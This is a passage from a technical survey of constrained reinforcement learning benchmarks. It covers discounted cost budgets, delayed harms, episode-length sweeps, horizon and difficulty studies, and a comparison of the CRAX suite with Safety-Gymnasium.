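which for γ = 0.99 is 4.3 at 200 steps, 4.97 at 500 and 5.0 at both 1,000 and 2,000. A discounted budget of 25 could therefore never bind, even if the machine ran forever. The proportional budgets run from 5 to 50 over the four lengths and wouldn't bind either. To hold the machine to half its steps fast, the discounted budget would have to be about 2.2 at 200 steps and 2.5 at the longer lengths.

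Even a budget of 2.5 leaves the real cost wide open, because it matters so much when the fast steps happen. These schedules all cover 1,000 steps:

| Schedule | Discounted cost | Actual expected cost | Actual expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast for 69 steps, then slow | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1,069 |
| Fast half the time throughout | 2.5 | 25 | 1,500 |
| Slow for 69 steps, then fast | 2.5 | 46.6 | 1,931 |

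The schedules also have the same discounted return, about 150, so an agent trained only on discounted totals has no reason to prefer one to another. The last schedule badly fails the usual undiscounted limit of 25. An agent that can't observe the time could only follow the middle schedule, unless something in its observations changes during the episode.

Many programs use γ to predict future cost but compare the undiscounted cost with the budget. CRAX's PPO-Lagrangian seems to work this way. When Tomilin and colleagues raised γ from 0.95 to 0.995 on Point Push, the reward fell from 33.8 to 14.7 while the cost stayed at about 25. These are averages of only three seeds, but we would expect the cost to stay steady if the penalty weight responds to the undiscounted total.

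### When the harm comes later

Now suppose the machine's harms arrive k steps after the fast step that caused them. At γ = 0.99, a harm has a weight of 0.90 when k = 10, 0.37 when k = 100, and about 0.007 when k = 500. *SCPO* trains with a separate discount factor of 0.995 for safety, which would raise the weight at k = 500 to 0.08.

A Lagrangian method can compensate, at least in principle, by raising its penalty weight λ. A fast step gains 1 in reward and adds 0.05γᵏ in discounted expected cost, so the agent prefers to run fast whenever

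$$\lambda<\frac{20}{\gamma^{k}} .$$

The weight λ has to reach 20 before the agent slows down if the harm is immediate, and about 3,000 if the harm is delayed by 500 steps. Since λ keeps rising while the cost is over budget, it may eventually reach 3,000, but a weight that large also multiplies any error in the predicted cost. If the code caps λ, as CRAX's version of SAC-Lagrangian does at 2, it may never get high enough.

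The delay also interacts with episode length. A harm due after the last step never appears in the episode's cost, so the last k fast steps are free. With d = 25, the best share becomes

$$x=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{500+k}{H}\Big)\qquad\text{for }H>k .$$

For H = 1,000 and k = 500, the best share is 1. The machine runs fast throughout and causes an expected 50 harms, but the episode records only 25, so the policy passes. At 2,000 steps, the recorded share of the harm is larger and the best share drops to 0.5. In this case, shortening the episodes makes the agent look safer by leaving out harm it caused. Recording the cost when the agent acts would fix this, as would extending each evaluation by k slow steps.

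### What else changes with the step limit

So far the machine has followed the best possible policy. A trained agent has to learn its policy, and changing H also changes the training conditions.

With a fixed number of training steps, longer episodes mean fewer of them. Ten million steps make 50,000 episodes of 200 steps but only 5,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. If a method updates its policy every 20,000 steps, each batch holds 100 of the short episodes or 10 of the long ones. For the machine, the average cost per step has a standard error of about 4 per cent either way, because the steps are independent of one another. For a robot that gets one layout per episode, the estimate is less reliable with long episodes, because each batch covers only 10 layouts instead of 100 and one awkward layout can distort the result.

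**Cut-offs that look like endings.** A learner that treats a step limit as a true ending underestimates future cost. It should instead bootstrap, which means adding its own prediction for the next state to the cost of the last step. Applied to cost, the correct target in the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for users of Gymnasium, is

$$y=c+\gamma\,(1-\text{terminated})\,\hat V_c(s'),$$

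where V̂ is the predicted future cost and s′ the next state.

The size of the underestimate depends on H, which is what makes it a problem for a sweep. For an agent with a steady cost of 0.025 per step and no clock, the correct prediction is 2.5. If one update in H leaves out the future, one-step predictions settle at

$$\hat V_c=\frac{0.025}{1-\gamma\,(1-1/H)},$$

or 1.67, 2.09, 2.27 and 2.38 at the four lengths. The faulty code underestimates future cost by a third at 200 steps and by only 5 per cent at 2,000, so part of any trend in the results would come from the bug.

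The mistake is common. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled cut-offs correctly.

Bootstrapping at the time limit is right only if the task would have continued past it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) separates two cases. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should see how much time remains, because the best action may depend on it. If the limit is there only to add variety to training, the agent doesn't need to see the remaining time, and the learner should bootstrap at the limit.

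One of their small tasks closely resembles the two-speed machine. A car sits in a queue, nine places from the exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward 50 per cent of the time, while overtaking succeeds 80 per cent of the time but has a 10 per cent chance of a crash. When its observation included the remaining time, PPO learned to choose between the two actions based on the time left and the car's distance from the exit. Without the remaining time, PPO settled on a fixed mixture of the two actions that depended on the seed.

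The two treatments can produce very different behaviour from the same robot. Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged hopper in 300-step episodes with the remaining time visible, and it learned to throw itself forwards just before the end, where it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Another hopper, trained in 200-step episodes with bootstrapping at the cut-off, hopped for at least a million steps. These experiments measured only reward, but an agent could similarly learn to save its most dangerous driving for the last few steps, when the consequences would come after the episode ends.

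Standard safety tasks may not include the time in the agent's observations. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the observation for one Circle task has 28 numbers, all from motion sensors and a distance sensor. At γ = 0.99 the agent looks ahead about 100 steps, so it can anticipate the end of the episode for half of a 200-step episode but only a twentieth of a 2,000-step one. Leaving out the time therefore matters more when episodes are short. Pardo and colleagues make a similar point about why agents that don't observe the time often do reasonably well.

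The time wrapper in SB3-Contrib's *Gym Wrappers* gives the agent the remaining time as a fraction of the episode. It defaults to 1,000 steps if it finds no step limit, so a sweep over episode lengths has to set the limit for each one. The wrapper also has a test mode that holds the time value at zero, to check whether the agent has memorised a sequence of actions.

Tomilin and colleagues update their penalty weights by comparing the cost per step with the budget per step, d/H, while other programs compare the cost of a whole episode with d. Suppose the machine always runs fast and d = 25. Its excess per episode is 25 at 1,000 steps and 75 at 2,000, a factor of three, but its excess per step is 0.025 and 0.0375, a factor of 1.5. With the same learning rate, episode length therefore affects λ differently in the two programs. CRAX's SAC-Lagrangian also divides the learning rate by the episode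 length. None of these choices is wrong, but each affects how quickly λ rises in response to a violation, and so how much harm the agent does during training.

### A sweep on a standard task

The machine is too simple to rank methods, so a real study would vary the length of an established task. SafetyPointGoal1-v0, the rebuilt robot-and-hazards task, is a natural choice because several libraries have published scores for it at 1,000 steps and d = 25. A workable protocol is:

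1. **Choose the budget rule before training.** Use d = 25 throughout to study a fixed allowance, or 0.025H to study length at a constant standard. The two rules coincide at 1,000 steps, so running both over four lengths takes seven settings rather than eight. The share of harm-free episodes comes from the same runs at no extra cost.

2. **Set the length where the task sets it.** A second step limit around a Gymnasium environment can only shorten its episodes, because the inner limit still cuts them off first. Safety-Gymnasium's package page shows custom tasks fixing their own length through a value called `num_steps`, and a 2,000-step run probably has to raise that value. Count the steps of a few random episodes to make sure, and check that they end in truncation.

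3. **Train plain PPO at every length.** In OmniSafe's results its cost on this task was 55.7 per 1,000 steps, which puts H* at about 450. At 200 steps its cost would be about 11, so a budget of 25 would probably have no effect, and 500 steps would be close to the edge. Differences between safe methods at those lengths would say little about how they handle a constraint.

4. **Keep γ fixed and note the harm delay.** Hazards on this task have no delay, so 0.99 is defensible at every length. If look-ahead is of interest, vary γ in a separate sweep at 1,000 steps.

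5. **Decide whether the limit belongs to the task.** If it does, give every agent a clock and treat the limit as a true ending. If it doesn't, leave out the clock and bootstrap at the cut-off. Whichever it is, use it at all four lengths.

6. **Hold training steps constant and report the number of episodes.** An extra pair of runs at 200 and 2,000 steps with equal numbers of episodes would show how much of the effect comes from seeing fewer layouts.

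7. **Record λ throughout training**, and state whether its update uses d or d/H.

8. **Evaluate every final policy at its own length and at 2,000 steps.** An agent trained in short episodes may be perfectly good in long ones, as the hopper was. Report the cost per step as well as per episode.

The settings have to include the suite's default length, since only that length has published scores to compare against. When Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX's Ant task against the original in Safety-Gymnasium, they halved CRAX's usual episode length to 1,000 steps so that the returns were on the same scale. For PointGoal1, a good reference is OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 18.5 and a cost of 23.0 after 10 million steps, because its results vary less than PPO-Lagrangian's. The published agents learned under the library's own treatment of the time limit, so if the sweep adds a clock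 or changes the bootstrapping, the 1,000-step setting needs one more set of runs without those changes. If those runs don't come close to the published score, there is little point in running the other lengths until the cause is known.

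## Studies that vary the horizon or compute a task's difficulty

On the two-speed machine, longer episodes required no more planning, so length alone did not make the task harder. In most tasks, though, an early action can affect what happens hundreds of steps later. Four recent studies help separate length from other sources of difficulty, but only one, on mazes and robot arms, trains agents with a safety budget.

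### Making only the horizon longer

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, study horizon without safety constraints. Their simplest task is a combination lock with H states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the best policy moves forward in every state. Park and colleagues vary H from 256 to 4,096.

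A longer lock also has more correct actions to memorise, so a falling success rate wouldn't prove that the horizon was to blame. Park and colleagues therefore compared two learners on the same locks. Both are versions of DQN, a method that learns Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after action a in state s. One version trains each prediction towards the next reward plus its own prediction for the next state. The other adds up 64 rewards before it relies on a prediction:

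$$y_t=\sum_{i=0}^{63} r_{t+i}+\max_a Q(s_{t+64},a).$$

Both learners have the same correct values to learn, but on the longest lock, information about the goal passes through about 4,095 predictions in the one-step learner and only 64 in the 64-step learner. If each prediction added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the errors at the start of the lock would be about 41 and 0.64, respectively.

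The experiment fits this explanation. As the lock got longer, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the 64-step learner's. The two learners had similar errors against their own training targets, but the one-step learner's predictions were much further from the true values and got worse with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. The data suited each learner in a way that few real datasets would. The 64-step learner, for example, had runs of 64 correct or 64 wrong actions.

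Park and colleagues then moved to simulated robots and offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. A robot arm rearranges eight cubes or solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and a humanoid navigates a giant maze. The datasets range from one million to one billion recorded steps. To exclude other difficulties, they gave agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that were unlike the recordings. They also checked that the standard methods could learn versions of the tasks with fewer objects from data collected in the same way.

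These are the average success rates on the 20-button puzzle, in per cent:

| Recorded steps | SAC+BC, one-step targets | SAC+BC, 25-step targets | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | 19 | 40 | 95 |
| 100 million | 19 | 71 | 96 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 96 |

SAC+BC is SAC with an added incentive to stay close to the recorded actions. SHARSA, Park and colleagues' own method, also splits the policy into one part that picks a subgoal 25 steps ahead and another that tries to reach it. A thousand times more data did not improve one-step SAC+BC, though it was the best of the three methods on one million steps, a typical size for such datasets. A study that stopped at that size would have ranked the methods in the opposite order.

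On the eight-cube task, both versions of SAC+BC scored zero at every data size, so longer targets weren't enough. With a billion steps of data, the four methods that used subgoals succeeded 16 to 27 per cent of the time. The one that scored 27 per cent only imitates the recordings and doesn't predict rewards. SHARSA's success rate fell from 36 to 21 per cent when its data grew from 100 million to a billion steps.

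The robot tasks don't isolate the effect of horizon as well as the lock does. Going from two cubes to eight adds objects as well as steps, and Park and colleagues also raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 and doubled the number of training updates. Their comparison of one-step and 25-step targets on the same puzzle is better evidence because the task and network stay the same, although they tuned the strength of imitation separately for each version.

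The results give a reason to check whether errors in predicted cost also build up over long horizons, since many safe learning methods predict future cost in much the same way as future reward. Such errors are most likely to build up in methods that learn from stored experience with one-step targets. If a harm occurs 100 steps after the action that caused it, one-step learning has to pass that information back through 100 predictions, while 50-step targets need only two.

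Longer targets could also attribute costs to the wrong actions. If the recorded robot drove through a hazard 30 steps after an action, a 50-step target counts the hazard's cost against that action, even when the new policy would have steered around the hazard. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour over short stretches of the recordings, and recordings of unsafe driving may not meet that condition.

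### "Long-horizon" tasks with short episodes

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) includes safety constraints by adding costs to two existing tasks. In SafeAntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to a wall. The robot senses its own position and joints but not the obstacles. In SafePusher, a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target and incurs a cost while the object is in a hazardous area.

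Gorbov and colleagues call both tasks long-horizon and Safety Gym's goal tasks short-horizon. The numbers look odd beside those labels. For PointGoal1, the table assumes Safety Gym's standard episode length:

| Task | Label | Episode length | Cost budget | Allowance per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePusher | Long-horizon | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| SafeAntMaze, C-shaped | Long-horizon | 500 | 25 | 0.05 |
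| SafeAntMaze, W-shaped | Long-horizon | 500 | 200 | 0.4 |
| PointGoal1 | Short-horizon | 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 |

The labels reflect how hard the robots are to control. The ant has eight motors and the arm seven, while Safety Gym's Point robot has two. Gorbov and colleagues note that the best policy in Safety Gym reaches a goal in 100 to 200 steps on average. A SafePusher episode lasts only 100 steps, so the "long-horizon" task ends before a robot on the "short-horizon" task would usually reach its first goal.

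They define a long-horizon problem as one with many steps, complex dynamics or sparse rewards, but only the number of steps measures time. Anyone who calls a problem long-horizon should therefore report the episode length, the number of steps a good policy needs to reach the goal and, for a safety task, the harm delay. The harm delay is zero in all four tasks above.

Look-ahead needs to be reported separately, and a single agent can have two values for it. Gorbov and colleagues' method, ITES, has a high-level policy that sets a subgoal every 20 steps in the maze and a low-level policy that moves the joints. The high-level γ of 0.99 applies once per subgoal, which gives a look-ahead of about 100 subgoals, or 2,000 steps, four times the episode length. The low-level γ of 0.95 gives a look-ahead of about 20 steps.

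ITES also learns to predict whether a subgoal is safe, and it learns a model of the robot's movements that it uses to simulate actions. In the C-shaped maze, it reached the goal in 88 per cent of evaluation episodes, at an average cost of 15.2. CUP, FOCOPS and SafeDreamer, a method that plans using a learned model, never reached the goal. All three met the cost budget, mainly because their robots stood still. On SafePusher, ITES succeeded 42 per cent of the time, and no other method in the results table exceeded 5 per cent.

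The reward depends on distance to the goal, and the way around the wall first leads away from the goal. As Gorbov and colleagues explain, a policy that follows the immediate reward gets stuck. A shorter maze with the same wall would pose the same exploration problem, so these results don't show that the other methods failed because of the task's length. In the C-shaped maze, a simpler method with subgoals and a Lagrangian penalty had a success rate similar to that of ITES, but ITES had 42 per cent lower cost violations. The subgoals therefore seem to account for most of the success, and ITES's safety models for the lower cost.

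Gorbov and colleagues also write that ITES meets its budget consistently across seeds. But its average cost over five seeds in the C-shaped maze is 15.2 ± 17.3. If the 17.3 is a standard deviation across those seeds, at least one seed must have exceeded the budget of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't have a standard deviation above about 14.

In the PointGoal1 comparison, PPO-Lagrangian and ITES may have trained with different cost budgets. PPO-Lagrangian's reward of 12.96 ± 6.95 and cost of 25.80 ± 34.99 match OmniSafe's published figures after rounding. If the numbers came from OmniSafe, PPO-Lagrangian trained with a budget of 25 and ITES with a budget of 40. ITES earned more reward, at 19.6, but its cost of 32.8 would have exceeded the stricter limit.

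### Calculating difficulty before training

A difficulty measure calculated from the task might be better than a label. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) introduces Pharos, a library that computes such measures for tasks without safety constraints. The measures come from the theory of tabular learning, in which an agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action.

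One measure is the diameter. For each pair of states, it takes the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one to the other, and then picks the worst pair:

$$D=\max_{s,s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ T^{\pi}_{s\to s'}.$$

A large diameter means that some states are hard to reach, so exploring is slow. It doesn't take rewards into account. The other measure uses suboptimality gaps,

$$\Delta(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a),$$

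where V\* is the best possible future reward from state s, and Q\* is what remains possible after taking action a first. A small gap makes a wrong action hard to recognise, so the measure adds up 1/Δ over the wrong actions.

The combination lock shows how differently they respond to length. Getting from the first state to the last takes H − 1 steps, so the diameter rises from 255 to 4,095 as H goes from 256 to 4,096. A wrong action in the state i steps from the start wastes i + 1 steps, including the wrong one. Without discounting, the gap measure is therefore

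$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{H-1},$$

which is 6.1 for the shortest lock and 8.9 for the longest. By one measure the longest lock is 16 times harder, and by the other it is less than 1.5 times harder. Neither number depends on the learner, so neither could predict that 64-step targets would help.

Conserva and colleagues mainly object that neither measure includes what the agent observes. An agent can receive the same grid world as a few numbers or as an image. The states, actions and rewards are identical, so each measure has the same value for both versions, but the image is usually much harder to learn from. After training tabular Q-learning and DQN on tasks in Pharos, they conclude that the form of the observation often matters more than the underlying difficulty, and that tabular measures alone predict deep agents' performance poorly.

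A task can also be easier for an agent with a neural network than for one that uses a table. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a road full of cars, a network that learns to avoid cars in one lane can apply what it learned to the others. An agent that uses a table must learn each position separately. Theorists have proposed measures that account for this transfer, but Conserva and colleagues find them impractical. One, the eluder dimension, can be exponentially large even for a shallow network, and another, the decision-estimation coefficient, is too hard to compute.

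The tabular measures also need a list of states. Pharos can handle millions of states, but a robot's sensor readings vary continuously. Even rounding each of the 28 numbers in the Safety-Gymnasium Circle observation to ten levels would give 10²⁸ combinations.

Neither measure includes a cost budget, which is a further limitation for safe learning. On the two-speed machine, the gap between the speeds is 1 whatever the budget. Subtracting the cost with a Lagrangian weight doesn't fix this. At a weight of 20, where the machine can mix its two speeds, the gap is zero, so 1/Δ is infinite even though the task is easy.

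### Building a task backwards from its answer

In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) take another approach to generating control tasks. They choose the answer first and then construct a task to fit it. Each task has one total to minimise and no separate safety budget. Control engineers call that total a "cost", but it is called a loss here to distinguish it from the safety cost.

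A small example with one number s as the state and no discounting shows the steps:

1. **Choose the answer.** Let the lowest possible total loss from state s be V\*(s) = 2s².
2. **Choose the loss and the effect of an action.** Each step has a loss of s² + 2a², and the action a is added to the state. Without any action, the state would move to f(s), which is still unknown. The next state is therefore f(s) + a.
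3. **Find the best action.** It minimises 2a² + 2(f + a)², the loss from the action plus the best possible loss afterwards. The answer is a = −f/2, and the minimum is f².
4. **Solve for the missing part of the task.** The lowest total from s must equal this step's loss plus the lowest total afterwards, so 2s² = s² + f². Both f = s and f = −s satisfy this.
5. **Check the result.** With f = s, the best action is −s/2, which halves the state at every step. Any other action adds (s + 2a)² to the total. That is never negative, and it is zero only for the best action.
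6. **Hide the answer.** The agent trains on the rule "next state = s + a" and its loss. The researcher keeps the best policy for evaluation.

In tasks with more dimensions, the choice between s and −s becomes a choice of rotation, which can change from state to state. The rotation complicates the movement without changing the best possible total. Ouerdane and colleagues use such rotations to build robot arms with any number of links.

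A known optimum is especially useful when episodes have different lengths. Suppose the example starts at s = 10, where the lowest possible loss is 200. An agent that does nothing loses 100 per step, so after two steps its total is 200, which looks perfect. But it has made no progress, and the best policy would still lose 200 from there. Ouerdane and colleagues avoid the error by adding the best possible future loss at the cut-off:

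$$\text{gap}_T=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\ell_t+\gamma^T V^*(s_T)\big]-V^*(s_0)}{|V^*(s_0)|+\varepsilon},$$

where ℓ is the loss at each step, T is the number of steps and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The idle agent's gap is (200 + 200 − 200)/200, or 100 per cent.

If the time limit is part of the task, this correction no longer applies, and the optimum depends on the episode length. Working backwards from the last step gives lowest possible totals of 100, 166.7 and 190.9 for episodes of one, two and three steps, approaching 200 as episodes get longer. Comparing each agent in a horizon sweep with the optimum for its episode length can then show whether a worse result comes from a harder task or a worse agent.

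### What the known optima revealed

In one experiment, which Ouerdane and colleagues reprint from an earlier paper, PPO trained on 160 generated tasks, using the Adam optimiser in half of the runs and a variant, RAdam, in the other half. The variance of the loss, measured as a multiple of the optimum, differed by a factor of 2.6 between the two optimisers. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, but such scores are often skewed.

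Another set of experiments compared PPO with A2C, SAC, TD3 and DDPG. On the robot arm, TD3 came closest to the optimum when episodes started in random positions, but PPO was clearly best when they always started in the same position. PPO also did best in 700-step episodes with a vehicle that responds to commands only after a delay. These results don't show how episode length affects the ranking, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

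On a simulated quadcopter, PPO and SAC performed best and almost equally well, but their losses were still about 60 per cent above the optimum. An ordinary ranking would not have shown this gap. The quadcopter results come from an earlier paper, and their confidence intervals were computed by resampling evaluation episodes, so the intervals may understate how much a new training run would change the scores.

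The construction has limits. The optimum for continuous-time equations of motion is not exact in a simulator that advances in small steps, so Ouerdane and colleagues use discrete-time equations to measure distance from the optimum. Their random disturbances must average zero and be independent from one step to the next, which rules out a gust of wind that lasts for several steps. An agent that does well on a task with a formula for the optimum may still do poorly among Safety Gym's hazards.

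To add a safety budget to the small example, we can treat s² as the safety cost, such as the danger of being far from a safe path, and 2a² as the effort to minimise. Starting from 10, the best policy has a total safety cost of 133.3 and a total effort of 66.7. No policy can bring their sum below 200, so any policy with a safety cost of at most 133.3 needs an effort of at least 66.7. The best policy therefore exactly solves the constrained problem with a budget of d = 133.3. Choosing a different weight for the safety cost at the outset would give an exact solution for a different budget.

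### Length is only one source of difficulty

None of the four studies supports using the length of a lock or an episode as a measure of difficulty, even though a designer can set that length exactly. The learner's training targets changed the success rate on locks of the same length, and different starting positions changed which method performed best on the same robot arm. Conserva and colleagues found that a change of observation can matter more than the structure of the task. Several safe methods failed in the C-shaped maze because they had to move away from the goal before they could reach it.

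A sweep over episode length with a single method measures how well that method handles longer episodes, under one observation and one set of starting positions. The results would be easier to interpret alongside those of a second version that differs only in the number of steps in its cost targets. If the version with longer targets declines less as episodes lengthen, accumulated prediction errors are a likely cause of the other version's decline. If both decline together, exploration or the budget rule is a more likely cause.

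## CRAX: a faster suite checked against the one it descends from

Controlled sweeps take many training runs. Testing two versions of a method with ten seeds each at all seven settings of the episode-length sweep would take 140 runs. CRAX (Constrained RL Accelerated with JAX), the 2026 suite that several earlier examples came from, is meant to make studies of this size practical. JAX is a library that compiles numerical Python code for graphics processors.

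Descriptions of CRAX differ because its paper has changed. The first abstract by Tomilin and colleagues, from June 2026, describes six families of tasks plus three tasks for particular robots, six safe methods and a speed-up of about 100 times. The current version has eight tasks, eight robots, seven safe methods and a claimed speed-up of up to 200 times.

### Simulation and learning on one chip

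In the usual arrangement, an ordinary processor (CPU) simulates the robots, and the learner spends much of its time waiting for experience. CRAX does both jobs on a graphics processor (GPU). It simulates the robots with MJX, a version of MuJoCo for such chips, and JAX compiles the simulation and the learning into a single program:

1. The GPU advances 2,048 copies of the task together, each with its own robot.
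2. Each copy runs for eight steps at a time, and the resulting observations, rewards and costs stay in the GPU's memory.
3. The learning method updates the policy from this experience.
4. The new policy controls all the copies, and the cycle starts again.

This suits a GPU, which can perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a robot-learning framework that also builds on MJX, describes walking and manipulation tasks that once took days on several machines and now take minutes or hours on one GPU.

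The advantage disappears when few environments run in parallel. According to MuJoCo's documentation, MJX can be ten times slower than the ordinary version on a single scene, and it handles large scenes with many contacts poorly. Tomilin and colleagues ran Point Goal, Ant Velocity and Humanoid Velocity in both suites on identical hardware, and Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few parallel environments. It levelled off at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 environments. CRAX kept speeding up into the thousands of environments and peaked at about 340,000 steps per second on Humanoid Velocity and about a million on the other two tasks. Its peak was 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's.

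CRAX's main results cover eight methods (including plain PPO), eight tasks, three levels and ten seeds, for a total of 1,920 runs of 500 million steps each. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one high-end GPU and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. If anything, the Safety-Gymnasium estimate is low, because at 20,000 steps per second the main results alone would take about a year and a half.

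CRAX uses its extra speed to train for longer on harder tasks, though, so a single experiment may not finish any sooner. OmniSafe's published runs last 10 million steps, which take about eight minutes to simulate at 20,000 steps per second. CRAX's 500 million steps also take about eight minutes, at a million per second.

The design also favours PPO over SAC. PPO's regular cycle of collecting experience and learning from it compiles into one program, while SAC is slowed by repeatedly reading and writing stored experience. On Reacher Reach, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, a full run took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 with SAC. However, SAC-Lagrangian met the cost budget on all four tasks where Tomilin and colleagues tried it, and on Humanoid Height it earned a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. The main comparison includes no method of this kind, so its ranking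 leaves out a serious competitor.

### Three levels, mostly one change at a time

Every CRAX task has three levels. The first should let most existing methods learn something reasonable, and the third should leave plenty of room for better ones. In most tasks, one main setting changes between levels:

| Task | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Height | Greatest height of the robot's centre of mass without cost | 1.30 m | 1.15 m | 1.00 m |
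| Walker Pathway | Largest gap between hazards | 6 m | 4 m | 2 m |
| Reacher Reach | Number of hazards | 4 | 7 | 10 |

This makes a change in score easier to explain than in Safety Gym, where moving up a level can add objects and also change which of them count as harmful. But two of CRAX's navigation tasks change several things at once. In Point Goal, Level 1 has 12 hazards that the robot can drive through, Level 2 has 8 of these and 8 solid ones, and Level 3 has 12 drive-through hazards and 8 solid ones. The goals also shrink, and some of the hazards at Level 3 are square. The cost of driving through a round hazard rises towards its centre, while the cost inside a square one is the same everywhere, so the measure of harm also differs between levels. In Point Circle, the permitted area shrinks from 1.125 to 0.975 units either side of the centre, and the number of hazards rises from zero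 to two. The boundary limits the robot in one direction at Level 1 and in both from Level 2.

Tomilin and colleagues set the speed limits for the three Velocity levels at 1, 0.75 and 0.5 times a baseline, which they describe as the speed an unconstrained agent reaches. Their Level 1 limits for the hopper, ant, humanoid and walker match, after rounding, those in Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation. But the documentation defines those limits as half the top speed of a PPO agent after a million training steps. If so, Level 1 allows half of that agent's top speed and Level 3 a quarter.

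### When a harder level earns more

Harder levels don't always lower the reward. These are some of the average rewards, with costs in brackets:

| Task and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, PPO | 36.6 (100.4) | 30.0 (97.3) | 25.7 (192.7) |
| Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 (24.9) | 16.7 (7.3) | 7.0 (18.8) |
| Point Goal, FOCOPS | 37.2 (25.1) | 73.3 (24.6) | 63.6 (26.6) |
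| Point Goal, PPO-Sauté | 33.9 (94.0) | 61.3 (126.9) | 52.7 (191.0) |
| Walker Pathway, PPO | 8,262 (15.0) | 10,434 (21.8) | 11,025 (36.7) |

The Walker Pathway row probably reflects chance. The walker's feet pass through the hazards, so the hazards affect only the cost, which PPO ignores. The task's three levels should therefore be nearly the same problem for PPO, yet its reward is a third higher at Level 3 than at Level 1.

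By the same reasoning, PPO gives a rough check on noise in other tasks where the level changes only the cost. On Reacher Reach, its reward stays between 204 and 206, which suggests little noise. On Humanoid Height, it falls from 5,230 to 3,532 between the first two levels, although the "ceiling" affects only the cost and doesn't physically block the robot. On Humanoid Velocity, it falls from 5,966 at Level 2 to 2,583 at Level 3. If PPO's reward can change this much for reasons unrelated to the task, a similar drop for a safe method on the humanoid is poor evidence that the stricter rule caused it.

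Point Goal is harder to explain. At Level 1, all eight methods earn between 27 and 37. At Level 2, FOCOPS, P3O and PPO-Sauté earn between 61 and 73, while the other five, including plain PPO, earn 30 or less. PPO-Sauté earns twice as much as PPO. We would expect the two to earn about the same, because PPO-Sauté ends up far over the cost limit, much as PPO does, even though it gives the agent its remaining budget as an observation. The three higher-earning methods may have found a strategy that the others missed, or the two groups may have trained on different versions of the level. Tomilin and colleagues don't discuss the split, and their tables don't contain enough information to explain it.

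At the highest difficulty, some tasks are too hard to distinguish the methods. Spider Lift gives a six-legged robot a cost for each forbidden foot that touches the floor, and at Level 3 only the two middle feet may touch it. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO all kept their costs below 2 at that level, but none earned a reward above 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6.

The levels can also serve as a curriculum. Tomilin and colleagues split the usual number of training steps equally across the three levels and compared the result with training only on Level 3. The curriculum helped on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, and for most methods on Reacher Reach, but not on Point Goal. They also tried starting safe methods from a policy that PPO had trained without a cost limit. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS then exceeded the limit, perhaps because unsafe behavior is hard to unlearn.

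### The Ant test

CRAX's navigation and Velocity tasks descend from Safety-Gymnasium but are not copies. Point Goal, for example, has more goals and denser hazards inside a walled arena, and Tomilin and colleagues say its scores can't be compared with published ones. Velocity is easier to compare because it needs only a standard robot and a speed limit, and each speeding step has a cost of 1, according to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation. It is therefore the best task for checking whether CRAX behaves like Safety-Gymnasium.

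Tomilin and colleagues used the four-legged Ant, with a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second in both suites. They trained PPO-Lagrangian for 2 million steps with ten seeds and a cost budget of 25. They ran OmniSafe's version with its default settings in Safety-Gymnasium and their own version in CRAX. For the CRAX runs, they turned off their version's usual reward scaling and fixed episodes at 1,000 steps.

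Both set-ups reached a reward of about 3,000, with a cost that oscillated around 25. But CRAX's reward levelled off after about 1.0 million steps, against 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and its cost overshot the budget by less. Tomilin and colleagues list several differences that could account for this:

- **Contacts.** MJX and ordinary MuJoCo calculate contacts differently, so the same footfall can push the robot in slightly different ways.
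- **Networks and optimisers.** The two versions of PPO use networks of different sizes and different default settings for the optimiser.
- **Actions.** CRAX squashes every action into the permitted range before using it. OmniSafe passes on the raw number, and MuJoCo cuts it off at the motor.

The treatment of actions also changes the reward. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and the policy outputs 2. In OmniSafe, the effort penalty is proportional to the square of the raw command, 4, although the motor receives only 1. CRAX first uses the hyperbolic tangent to squash the 2 to 0.96, so the penalty is proportional to 0.93. The robots move almost identically, but the penalty is about four times as large in OmniSafe. This is why untrained agents began at about −175 in Safety-Gymnasium and −10 in CRAX. The gap closed as both policies moved away from such extreme commands.

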